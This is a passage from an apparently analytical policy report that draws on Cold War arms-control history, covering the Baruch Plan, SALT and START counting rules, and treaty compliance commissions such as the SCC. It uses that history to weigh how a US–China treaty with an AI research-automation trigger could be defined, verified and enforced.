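At the end of December 1946, the commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The text, which Gromyko had sent to Moscow earlier that month (Wilson Center, 1946), rejected a ban alone as insufficient and required it to be part of a treaty that also created a system of control, which ruled out the sequence Gromyko had proposed. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, the Soviet Union said it abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb.

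The commission's majority could not put the plan into effect over a Soviet veto in the Security Council. The Council sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947. The Soviet Union voted against a second report that September, and in May 1948 the commission admitted it had reached a stalemate. The Soviet position, in instructions from November 1948, was still that a proposed quota system for atomic production was useless without a ban on the weapons. The talks stopped a year later, after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb.

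### Whether the order caused the failure

One explanation is the dispute over the order of disarmament. Bernhard Bechhoefer, whose history of the negotiations Wu draws on, thought that when the bombs would be eliminated was perhaps the most fundamental difference between the Soviet and Western positions. The Soviet delegates' questions about this timing, and their stated reason for abstaining, support his view. Wu adds that the Americans designed a plan that would work technically and paid little attention to what the Soviet Union could accept.

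Other historians doubt that either government wanted an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They conclude that by mid-1946 the American administration had given up hope of international control and was negotiating for propaganda, and that the Soviet Union was doing the same while trying to learn about the American programme. They also cite a more extreme view, that Baruch designed his plan as a propaganda ploy.

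The Soviet archives give this explanation some support. In November 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed within two days. *The Manhattan Project* is therefore slightly unfair in claiming that neither side moved in the six months after Baruch's speech. A scientific adviser had warned Molotov in October that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether, so the concession could have been either a sincere step towards a deal or an attempt to look better at the United Nations. Holloway finds that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but does not infer that they thought an agreement possible or desirable.

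Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. A diplomat's memory after so long is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the timing of the Soviet crash programme, which began ten months before Baruch spoke and so cannot have been a reaction to the stages in his plan. The programme doesn't prove that Stalin would have refused any treaty, because a government can prepare for a race and still accept a good enough one.

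American officials also had reasons to avoid a deal. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm. According to Bechhoefer, American forces had shrunk so far by January 1947 that Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left the United States "naked". He suggests this may be why the Americans never explained the plan's stages in detail.

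The second explanation seems stronger, but the two overlap. If the Soviet government did not believe the United States would disarm later, it had reason both to reject Baruch's sequence and to build a bomb. Powell described this kind of commitment problem. The Americans could have tested how much the sequence mattered by offering to destroy some bombs as each part of the survey finished, but they never proposed a schedule that specific.

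### How far the case applies to AI

The Baruch Plan case suggests that if a state's obligation begins when safeguards are "adequate", its rival will ask who decides and when, and may assume the worst if it gets no answer. The case also shows that a government that misjudges a rival's progress can be too willing to wait. It cannot show that a better sequence of steps would have produced a treaty. Even if both sides' obligations had begun at the same time, they would have been unequal in 1946, because only the United States had atomic weapons to destroy.

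Zaidi and Dafoe advise readers to learn more from how the officials reasoned than from the outcome, which one large shock could have changed. They also list several differences from AI. States controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies develop most AI. Nuclear tests and supplies of material are easier to monitor, and the world had already seen what the bomb did to two cities. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a state can reliably retaliate after an attack, whereas AI has no obvious point beyond which further progress stops being useful. These differences suggest that a bargain over AI would be harder.

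Zaidi and Dafoe also mention differences that could make agreement on AI easier. The United States and the Soviet Union had incompatible economic systems and knew less about each other than today's great powers do. In 2021, they also contrasted nuclear secrecy with the openness of AI research, but leading American companies now keep their best models' weights private.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, had much weaker powers than Baruch's Authority and relied on partial measures against the spread of weapons. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), an essay by Signore Galilei, suggests that such targeted enforcement may be far more feasible for superintelligence than a single powerful monopoly. A research automation trigger would also be a partial measure, since it would leave each country's laboratories under national ownership.

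## Counting rules and definitions in the US–Soviet arms treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating limits on their long-range nuclear weapons in 1969, twenty years after the first Soviet bomb. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led to the SALT I agreements in 1972 and SALT II in 1979, and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) followed in 1991. Both countries had large arsenals by 1969, so the argument moved from who should disarm first to which weapons counted. Their forces differed so much that almost any definition favoured one of them. Negotiators often dealt with this by agreeing on counting rules, which set how an item is counted whatever it actually contains.

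### What made a weapon "strategic"

At the first meetings, in Helsinki, the two sides disagreed widely over which weapons were "strategic", according to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. As Russian Life (2007) explains, Soviet negotiators wanted to include any weapon that could reach the other country's territory. That would have covered America's forward-based systems, mainly aircraft in Europe and on carriers, but not similar Soviet aircraft in Eastern Europe, which could not reach the United States. The Americans wanted to include only weapons of intercontinental range, which left out both groups. They argued that their forward-based aircraft offset Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at American allies, and the Soviet definition left those missiles out too.

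Satellites could photograph the aircraft but not show what they would carry. In minutes the CIA has released, American officials struggle to agree even on a name for these weapons, a difficulty one of them calls "a major epistemological problem". David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, thought the military's preferred term, "nuclear-capable", was too broad, because only about 100 of several hundred aircraft might be reserved for nuclear use. Admiral Thomas Moorer of the Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that the rest could switch to nuclear use in about an hour.

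SALT I left out forward-based systems and long-range bombers. It froze missile launchers at 2,348 for the Soviet Union and 1,710 for the United States, and the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* treats the omissions as partial compensation for the lower American number. The omissions also left the United States something to trade later. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), prepared to help defend the agreements, includes an expected criticism that forward-based systems and allied forces were all the United States had left to bargain with.

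The Soviet side also tried to count the submarines of America's allies. Its chief negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, declared that the United States and its NATO allies could together have up to 50 modern missile submarines, and that the Soviet Union could build more if the allies did. The American delegation rejected this twice, according to documents in *SALT I*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit.

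President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, broke the deadlock at Vladivostok in November 1974 by agreeing that each country could have 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, as Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records. American forward-based aircraft didn't count towards the total. For land-based missiles, SALT II set the range threshold at 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. The American definition had prevailed, but Soviet negotiators had not given up on theirs. In the 1980s, *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, still objected to a Soviet definition that would limit all American nuclear systems but only long-range Soviet ones.

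### A "heavy" missile that nobody had defined

SALT I banned the conversion of launchers for light intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) into launchers for heavy ones. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) reproduces an official explanation that the ban would stop the Soviet Union from replacing its older missiles with ones like the SS-9, then its most powerful. But the agreement did not define "heavy". On the day of signing, the American delegation said it regretted the Soviet refusal to agree on a definition. It announced that the United States would count as heavy any ICBM "significantly greater" in volume than the largest existing light one, but the agreement did not oblige the Soviet Union to do the same.

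The two sides did agree to limit the size of silos, the underground launchers that satellites could photograph. A silo's dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If a state could add 15 per cent to both the diameter and the depth, the volume would grow by 52 per cent (1.15³ = 1.52), leaving room for a much larger missile.

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing some of its light SS-11 missiles with the SS-19, which could carry roughly three times the payload. The SS-19 was heavy by the American definition, which the Soviet Union had never accepted. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued in 1978 that the terms had been left undefined deliberately, since they affected systems that the Soviet Union was developing or about to test. This seems plausible, though the American government had also chosen to sign without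 a definition.

The definition of a heavy ICBM was still unsettled in November 1975, according to a note with the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975). SALT II defined it as one whose launch-weight or throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light ICBM already deployed, which was the SS-19. (Throw-weight is the weight of the warheads plus the equipment that aims and releases them.) The Soviet Union could therefore keep the SS-19 as a "light" missile, while the United States got a fixed upper limit on any missile that came after it.

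SALT II also replaced the silo rule with a 32 per cent limit on growth in volume. Making a silo 15 per cent wider without deepening it increases its volume by that amount (1.15² ≈ 1.32), so the negotiators probably wrote one reading of the old rule into the new treaty.

### Counting by type

A satellite can see a missile silo, but not how many warheads are under the missile's nose cone. Both countries were deploying multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets, so this was a problem for arms control. SALT II therefore classified missiles by their flight tests, which each country could watch with radar and other sensors. The treaty text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979) classes a missile as MIRVed if a state has ever flight-tested its type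 with two or more independently targetable warheads, even if the state has also tested it with one. Every launcher of a type tested for MIRVed missiles also counts as a MIRV launcher, except those used for tests and training.

The rule disadvantaged the Soviet Union more, because some of its MIRVed missile types also had single-warhead versions. The launchers at two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, looked alike but did not all hold MIRVed missiles. The Soviet side agreed to count every launcher there as MIRVed, and in return it got an agreement that didn't require American inspectors to look inside its missiles.

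The same method overcounted the warheads on the American Minuteman III. SALT II used past tests to limit how many warheads a missile could carry, and the Minuteman III had been tested with seven but never deployed with more than three. For 550 launchers, counting by tests gives 3,850 warheads, while counting by deployment gives at most 1,650. The overcount did not use up an American allowance, because SALT II did not limit total warheads. The testing rule could still have let the United States add 2,200 warheads without building a launcher, but the United States separately promised not to test or deploy the missile with more than three.

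SALT II allowed each party to test and deploy only one new type of light ICBM, so the parties also had to define when a modified missile became a new type. A missile was new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed from an existing type's by more than 5 per cent, or if it had a different number of stages or a different kind of propellant. Changes were measured against missiles tested by 1 May 1979, so a state couldn't add another 5 per cent every few years. The design of the one permitted new type became fixed at the 25th launch or just before deployment, whichever came first, so engineers had time to experiment.

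This rule probably restricted the Soviet Union more, because the Soviets tended to develop several missiles at once, while the United States mainly wanted to protect one, the MX. Photographs could reveal a missile's length and diameter, but estimates of its weight depended partly on telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test. SALT II banned encrypting telemetry when this impeded verification. The exact limit of 5 per cent did not prevent a dispute in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union described its SS-25 as a modernised SS-13 and the United States said its throw-weight had grown by much more than the rule allowed. The two governments disagreed about how much the SS-13 could carry.

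### Bombers inside and outside the count

SALT II named the existing heavy bomber types and required visible differences between aircraft with different missions. The Soviet Union had 31 tankers built on the frame of a Myasishchev bomber, and it agreed to alter them within six months so that satellites could confirm they were not bombers. It also won an exemption for the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft closely related to one of the named bombers.

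The Tu-22M bomber, which NATO called the Backfire, was much harder to classify. The Soviet Union called it a medium-range aircraft, while American critics said it could reach the United States, especially if it refuelled in the air. Satellites could measure the aircraft but not its range, which also depended on load, speed and altitude. A Ford administration paper held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library warned that conservatives might attack an agreement that did not limit the Backfire, because the Soviet Union could keep deploying it and weaken the American position in later talks.

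SALT II did not count the Soviet Backfire bomber toward its limits. Two days before the signing, Brezhnev handed President Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give the aircraft intercontinental range or increase its rate of production. He then confirmed that the rate would not exceed 30 a year, according to the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. Carter replied that the United States considered these commitments essential to the treaty. The exclusion favoured the Soviet Union, which had only 156 heavy bombers that counted but could build about 195 more Backfires before the treaty was due to expire at the end of 1985.

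American negotiators later worried about relying on such statements. During the START talks, the Soviet side offered to halve the total throw-weight of its missiles and record the promise in a unilateral statement. Paul Nitze, an American negotiator, doubted that this was formal enough, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The final treaty included a numerical limit on throw-weight. The Backfire remained outside START under another Soviet declaration.

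*Negotiating Primacy* (2025) says historians usually emphasise that START made large cuts in both launchers and warheads, whereas SALT had mostly frozen launchers. START limited each side to 6,000 warheads, so negotiators had to decide how many to attribute to a bomber. A bomber equipped only with bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead. An American bomber equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten, although it could carry up to 20, and a Soviet one counted as eight, although it could carry up to 16. These lower counts applied to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet cruise-missile bombers. Each additional bomber counted as the number of cruise missiles it was equipped to carry.

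The gap could be large, as an imaginary American fleet shows.

| Aircraft | Warheads each can carry | Warheads START counts | Warheads the fleet can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bombers with cruise missiles | 20 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 50 bombers with other nuclear weapons | 16 | 50 | 800 |
| Total | | 1,050 | 2,800 |

This fleet could carry 1,750 more warheads than the treaty counted. The rule favoured the United States, which had the larger bomber force. American negotiators defended the discount by arguing that bombers were less suited to a surprise attack than missiles, because they took hours to arrive and had to get past air defences. The two sides settled the one-warhead rule at the Reykjavik summit in 1986 and the cruise missile numbers in 1990. Satellites could count the bombers, and START added inspections to check which kind of weapon each was equipped to carry.

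### How the Soviet Union came to supply its own numbers

SALT I stopped both countries from building more ICBM launchers but did not state how many each had. Because Soviet negotiators were reluctant to supply data, the two sides worked largely from American estimates of Soviet forces. By American accounts, a Soviet general asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the civilians in his own delegation.

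This was workable for a freeze, since the United States could use satellites to look for new construction. But SALT II set equal totals and would have required both countries to remove some weapons, so they needed to agree on a starting point. The Americans pressed for a shared database. When the Soviets finally supplied figures, Semenov is said to have joked that the Americans had repealed 400 years of Russian history.

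The negotiators first agreed on figures for both countries as of 1 November 1978. At the signing on 18 June 1979, each delegation gave the other a signed statement of its country's current numbers.

| Weapons declared in June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Of these, launchers of MIRVed missiles | 550 | 608 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
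| Of these, launchers of MIRVed missiles | 496 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total launchers and bombers | 2,283 | 2,504 |

SALT II would have lowered the limit to 2,250 from 1981, so the United States would have had to remove 33 weapons and the Soviet Union 254. The treaty counted mothballed weapons, so the American total included bombers in storage.

The Soviet Union probably gave away few secrets, since American intelligence could already count the arms in each category. The declarations let each government compare the other's figures with its own estimates and ask about any difference. The parties were to report changes in ten categories at every regular session of the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that handled questions about the treaty. The Soviet number of MIRVed ICBM launchers had already risen by 32 between November and June.

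Nazarkin (2021), a former Soviet arms negotiator, recalls that SALT II never formally took effect because Carter withdrew it from Senate consideration. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how, under later treaties, states began to report the types and locations of their weapons as well as the numbers, and to let inspectors check. They accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. The Soviet government would not give a missile total in 1972, but by 1991 it had agreed to disclose where its missiles were.

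### Replacing what matters with what both sides can see

In most of these disputes, the parties wanted to limit something they could not observe, such as the number of warheads or the mission of an aircraft. They settled by counting something both could see and agreeing on a rule for converting it into what they wanted to limit. The rule could be inaccurate as long as both sides could apply it and neither thought the errors harmed it too much. When they found no convincing substitute, as with the Backfire bomber, they relied on a political promise.

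Counting only launchers can miss growth in the number of warheads. The United States had 1,710 missile launchers under SALT I in 1972 and declared the same number in 1979, but it had kept adding warheads. By 1979, 1,046 of those launchers were for MIRVed missiles, which carry several warheads each.

The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues in *AI Dialogue with China* that the United States should talk to China about AI but avoid formal limits, partly because it doubts that AI offers anything suitable to count. "There is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain," it writes, referring to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships by weight. It points out that the number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to its capability, and adds that a research programme that obeys a treaty would look the same as one that breaks it.

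SALT's units were also poor guides to capability, which weakens the point about parameters. One launcher might hold a single-warhead missile and another a Poseidon missile, which was tested with 14 warheads. Tonnage, too, was only a rough guide to a ship's fighting power. Japan's withdrawal from the naval treaties, which R Street cites as a warning, had little to do with the use of tonnage, since Japan left openly in 1934. Inspectors can also count some things in AI, including chips and, with more difficulty, training FLOP.

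R Street's second point is more serious, since automated research is much harder to see from outside than a new silo or a missile test. R Street's other example, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, is closer to this problem, because the Soviet Union joined it and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. Baker is more hopeful about AI and finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems. But his optimism depends on new ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. He also considers rules for training models on thousands of specialised chips, so his argument doesn't cover a laboratory whose existing models carry out the research.

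Negotiators could try to adapt the SALT II type rule. If any copy of a model had led a substantial research project in an agreed test, every copy would count as an automated researcher, whatever it was doing. Inspectors would not need to read each copy's work, but they would need to know which model was running. Developers can alter a model far more quickly than engineers can redesign a missile, so negotiators would also need a way to decide when an altered model counts as a new type. A 5 per cent test like the one for missiles would require measurable properties of models equivalent to weight and length.

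Overcounting would also be more expensive for AI models than for launchers, because customers pay to use the models. A START-style discount could reduce the cost by counting each chip in a commercial data centre as a tenth of a research chip. A company with 10,000 such chips would then declare the equivalent of 1,000. If it moved them all to research, 9,000 would go uncounted, and the switch might be as quick as rearming Admiral Moorer's aircraft.

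## Commissions that interpreted vague arms control terms

Counting rules settle only the cases that negotiators foresee. To handle other cases, the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission, a permanent body where they privately discussed what their treaties meant and whether each side was complying. Later treaties had similar commissions. A research automation trigger would probably need one too, because AI laboratories change their methods far faster than governments can rewrite a treaty.

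### How the Standing Consultative Commission worked

The U.S. and Soviet governments accepted the idea of a commission in 1969, before they had a treaty for it to interpret. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972, which limited defences against long-range missiles, provided for one, and the two governments' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972) established it that December. It met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either side could call an extra session.

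Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it wanted. The first American commissioner, Sidney Graybeal, had spent 14 years at the CIA working on foreign missiles and space activities. His Soviet counterpart, G. I. Ustinov, was a general. The meetings could be small. The CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974), a record of a June 1974 meeting, lists eleven people, including two interpreters.

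Graybeal and his successor, Robert Buchheim, described the commission's work at a secret hearing, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). The commission spent most of its time on practical procedures. For example, when a new Soviet missile submarine began sea trials, the Soviet Union had four months to finish dismantling the older launchers that the submarine replaced. A launcher counted as dismantled once restoring it would take longer than building a new one.

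In 1976 the Soviet Union missed the deadline for removing 41 old launchers. It admitted this before the Americans raised it, and agreed not to start sea trials of more new missile submarines until it had caught up. The previous year, American intelligence had expected the Soviets to report 6 submarine launchers above the level at which they had to start removing old ones. The Soviets reported 23, and American intelligence confirmed that figure. A state's own declaration can therefore be more accurate than its rival's estimate, at least when the state expects the rival to check.

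The Standing Consultative Commission's regulations required private proceedings unless both commissioners agreed otherwise. Graybeal thought privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguous event before outsiders called it a violation. Buchheim said Soviet officials would tolerate even the word "cheating" in private but reacted badly to it in public. But privacy also reduced public confidence. Senator Edmund Muskie complained that people tend to believe a specific accusation if they hear only a general assurance in reply.

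The commission could act only when both governments agreed. The regulations had no voting procedure, and with only two parties, a vote on any disagreement would have ended in a tie.

### "Tested in an ABM mode"

The ABM Treaty banned either side from testing ordinary air defence equipment "in an ABM mode", because a country with thousands of anti-aircraft missiles could otherwise turn them into a nationwide missile defence. The treaty did not define the phrase. In April 1972 the American delegation said it would count a radar as tested in this mode if, for example, the radar measured a target missile during re-entry. The delegation exempted radars used for range safety or for instrumentation (recording test data).

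In 1973 and 1974 the United States observed what looked like a radar from the Soviet SA-5 air defence system tracking long-range missiles during test flights. The Soviet Union might have been upgrading the SA-5 or only collecting precise data on its own missiles. American officials took time to check their facts, and the president decided which complaints to raise. The United States then asked for a special session of the commission, which met in early 1975.

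The Soviet side replied that it had tested no air defence radar in an ABM mode, and that the treaty did not limit the use of such radars for safety or instrumentation. The Americans had announced this exemption themselves, and Graybeal later conceded that their statement might have hurt their case. But the radar activity stopped soon after the complaint, as the United States had wanted, without any admission from the Soviet Union.

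The two sides still needed a definition, and they agreed on one in 1978. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI*, a radar counted as tested in an ABM mode if it did any of the following:

- It tracked a strategic missile and guided an interceptor towards it, whether or not the interceptor hit.
- It tracked and guided an interceptor missile.
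- It tracked a strategic missile while working with an ABM radar that was doing one of these jobs.

Early-warning radars and radars built and used only for instrumentation did not count. Both sides also promised not to use air defence radars at test ranges to measure strategic missiles, which closed the gap that the Soviet reply had relied on. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* and *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov* confirmed in the same words that a missile merely passing through a radar's field of view did not amount to tracking. Doubtful cases would go back to the commission, which would resolve them "on a mutually acceptable basis".

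The definition describes what a radar does and sets no limits on its power or size. Graybeal told the Senate that exact limits on this phrase could have invited the other side to design around them. Without such limits, however, arguments continued. In 1985 the two sides reached a further understanding about operating air defence and ABM equipment at the same time, but by 1988 the United States was complaining about two kinds of simultaneous operation that the understanding did not cover.

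### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

A large radar in the middle of a country could help direct a missile defence, so the ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outward. Radars for tracking objects in space were exempt. From July 1983 the United States complained about a radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, but the United States replied that it was designed to watch the horizon, as an early-warning radar would.

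The Americans were right that the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk was not a space radar. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) draws on a book by two former Soviet experts, who wrote that the site was chosen because of cost. A permitted site in the far north, such as Norilsk, had terrible weather and no infrastructure, so the defence minister and the General Staff preferred to build inland and call it a space radar.

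The commission played little part in the outcome. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* finds that the Reagan administration heavily downplayed it between 1981 and 1985, and that public accusations of cheating made useful discussion there harder. In 1985 the administration also adopted a looser reading of the ABM Treaty for its own missile defence research. The U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313* instructed the U.S. delegation to the 1988 treaty review to avoid technical discussion and to argue that the commission did not need to meet again that year. If the Soviet side proposed classifying radars by their measurable characteristics, the delegation was to reply that this would give only ambiguous results.

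The SCC had conducted earlier reviews, but in 1988 the director of the American arms control agency led the US team (Los Angeles Times, *U.S., Soviets End Test-Verification Talks; Broad Progress Cited*). The meeting broke up when the Soviet side refused to dismantle the radar, and the United States said new nuclear arms agreements were "impossible" until it was gone (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*).

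Foreign ministers settled the dispute. Eduard Shevardnadze at first offered to dismantle the radar if both countries promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for an agreed period, according to a State Department record. In September 1989 he told Secretary of State James Baker that the Soviet Union would take it down completely, and Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to President Bush that there were no conditions. Dismantling began the following spring, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported.

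Shevardnadze admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament that October. He implied that the military had misled civilian leaders about the radar's purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). If so, better discussions in Geneva might not have helped, since the Soviet commissioner could only have repeated what Moscow believed or wanted him to say. Giving way also required a much larger concession than in the SA-5 case, where the Soviet Union only had to stop using a radar in a particular way. But the case is not a fair test of what the commission could have done, because Washington had shown so little interest in it.

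### The 9M729 missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It had its own Special Verification Commission. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and the commission discussed the accusation in November 2016 and December 2017.

For years the United States did not name the missile in public, and Russia said the Americans had not given it enough information to answer. After Washington named the 9M729 in late 2017, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but denied that it broke the limit, and in January 2019 Russia gave its range as 480 kilometres. Krepon notes that Russian officials called the matter "technical", which neither the Obama nor the Trump administration accepted. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

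The two governments disagreed about how far the missile could fly, and the commission had no agreed test to settle this. The treaty's wording was not in dispute, because its 500-kilometre threshold was clear. Krepon's guess, which he calls speculative, is that Russia's General Staff wanted to recover weapons that Gorbachev had given up. If he is right, Russia had no reason to help the commission determine the missile's range.

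### The START and New START commissions

START I had a Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and New START, signed in 2010, had a Bilateral Consultative Commission. Like the SCC, both worked in private and by agreement, but they had many more shared facts to work with because the two treaties provided for regular data exchanges and on-site inspections.

The New START commission could not settle whether the United States had properly converted some of its submarine launchers and bombers so that they no longer counted toward the treaty's limits. Russia said it could not confirm that the changes were irreversible. The commission last met in October 2021. Russia postponed a session planned for Cairo in late 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty and the commission's mandate both expired on 5 February 2026, so any new treaty would have to create a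 new commission.

### Why some disputes were settled

In the SA-5 case, small technical teams talked in private about an event that both governments could observe, and neither government could outvote the other. These conditions probably helped. A Soviet general could let a practice lapse without publicly admitting to it, and he did not have to fear a hostile majority like the one the Soviet Union faced in the Baruch Plan talks.

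But the INF commission also had experts, privacy and no majority vote, and it failed. The two sides did not agree on the facts, and the Russian government may not have wanted to comply. The successes also concerned fairly small matters. Buchheim told the Senate that none of the Soviet practices in question had affected the strategic balance. He and Graybeal had both run the SALT commission and were speaking while the Senate considered SALT II, so they had some reason to present the commission's record favourably.

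### What an AI commission would need

A commission on research automation would need engineers who could read experiment logs and run agreed tests. The US–China incident channel has relied largely on senior officials, who would struggle to judge whether a model had led a research project. The commission would also need regular declarations from laboratories, and enough access to check them, before any dispute began. Otherwise the parties could agree on an exact threshold but still dispute the facts, as happened in the INF commission.

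It would also have to work much faster than its predecessors.

| Dispute | Complaint or admission | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late dismantling of launchers | Early 1976 | Soviet Union caught up by June 1976 | A few months |
| SA-5 radar | Early 1975 | Agreed definition in 1978 | About 3 years |
| Krasnoyarsk | July 1983 | Soviet promise to dismantle in September 1989 | About 6 years |
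| 9M729 | July 2014 | None before the United States left in August 2019 | About 5 years |

The share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose by about 25 percentage points between February and August 2026. At that rate, a commission that met every six months could find AI leading 50 per cent of a laboratory's research at one session and 75 per cent at the next. To stop the laboratory within five points of the threshold, the parties would have to act within about 36 days of the crossing. If the figures arrived a month late, the commission would have about six days to decide.

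Emergency sessions would speed up decisions but would still require consensus. The ABM Treaty's limits applied even when the SCC failed to agree, so the United States could keep demanding that the Soviet Union obey them. A trigger, by contrast, creates no obligation until the commission agrees that it has fired, which lets a state that has crossed the threshold keep working by disputing the evidence. Under joint activation either state can do this, since both would have to stop. Even if each government independently had a 70 per cent chance of accepting a correct finding, the commission would confirm it only 49 per cent of the time.

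Negotiators could reverse the default, so that a pause begins when either state asks for one and ends after a month unless both agree to continue. In the earlier example of joint activation, a state gained 3 from each month of its own research and lost 2 from each month of its rival's. Calling a false alarm would then leave it 1 worse off, because it would give up 3 to avoid losing 2. If it lost 4 from each month of its rival's research, calling a pause would leave it 1 better off. A state would therefore use the power mainly when its rival's work worried it more than its own delay. That might be the case whether or not anyone had crossed the threshold, so the treaty would have to limit how often each state could ask.

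The parties could also require consensus only for writing the rules, as the SCC did for dismantling launchers. They would agree in advance on a test and a deadline, and the obligation would begin automatically when a declared result passed the threshold. No state could then veto activation, but Graybeal's objection would apply to such an exact test, because laboratories could design their research around it. The commission would then have to revise the test, and the state that benefited from the loophole could block the revision.

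## When vague terms help an agreement and when they empty it

Laboratories can design around an exact test, and two rival governments may never agree on one. The governments could instead sign a qualitative trigger, such as "when AI systems carry out most AI research", and leave the meaning of "most" for later. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity, meaning deliberately unclear wording that lets each party sign while reading the text its own way. The term is usually credited to Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state (Byers, 2021). In *Still agreeing to disagree*, Byers studies UN Security Council resolutions on the use of force and rejects the view that such wording is a design weakness. Constructive ambiguity has a more mixed record outside the Council.

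### Vagueness, ambiguity and silence

A term is vague if it is unclear exactly where it stops applying. The US–China trade board that came out of the May 2026 summit seems to be meant for "non-sensitive goods", and Liu thinks a lot depends on that phrase. Soybeans clearly qualify and advanced chips clearly don't, but a machine tool might or might not.

A text is ambiguous if it has two distinct readings. "Half of AI research" could mean half of the tasks or half of the spending. A text can also be silent on a disputed question. After Israeli commandos freed hostages at Entebbe in Uganda in 1976, developed countries wanted a treaty that would oblige others to help them against hostage-takers, while developing countries feared that it would excuse military interventions. Byers (2004) explains in *Agreeing to Disagree* that the 1979 convention neither grants nor denies a right to rescue hostages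 by force in another country.

If a trigger's wording is only vague, a state far past the threshold cannot plausibly deny having crossed it. If the wording is ambiguous about whether to measure a laboratory's tasks or its spending, the dispute can last however far the state goes, because AI might do 95 per cent of the tasks while accounting for 40 per cent of the spending. If a treaty is silent about military laboratories, a government that reads silence as permission has a permanent exemption for them.

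### The case for unclear words

Vague wording can let governments sign an agreement when they could not agree on a clear text. Byers describes several motives for using it. A state that is losing an argument can use vague wording to limit the loss. Evenly matched negotiators can each claim victory at home, then apply their own reading and keep defending it in later talks. In 1975 the UN General Assembly even adopted two contradictory resolutions on Korea on the same day. One called the armistice indispensable to peace, and the other said no durable peace could be expected while the armistice stayed as it was.

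Vague terms also help a state hide its position. In the earlier example, Astria put the chance that Borea was close to automating its research at 50 per cent, then raised it to 73 per cent when Borea asked for a high threshold. If states close to automation and states far from it were equally willing to sign an agreement that set the threshold at "most AI research", Borea's signature would leave Astria's estimate at 50 per cent.

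Vague wording can also outlast changes in technology. A compute threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve, but "most AI research" would still mean something if laboratories stopped doing large training runs.

Whether these advantages justify a weaker obligation depends on how likely each treaty is to be signed and then to bind. Suppose the two governments have a 20 per cent chance of signing a precise treaty, which would have a 90 per cent chance of binding a state that crossed the threshold. The chance of a treaty that works is then 18 per cent. If they have an 80 per cent chance of signing a vague treaty, that approach is more likely to work as long as the treaty would bind in more than 22.5 per cent of cases (0.18 / 0.8), only a quarter of the precise treaty's rate. This calculation leaves out the harm a treaty does if governments relax because they wrongly think it will hold.

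### A trigger that the Security Council left unclear

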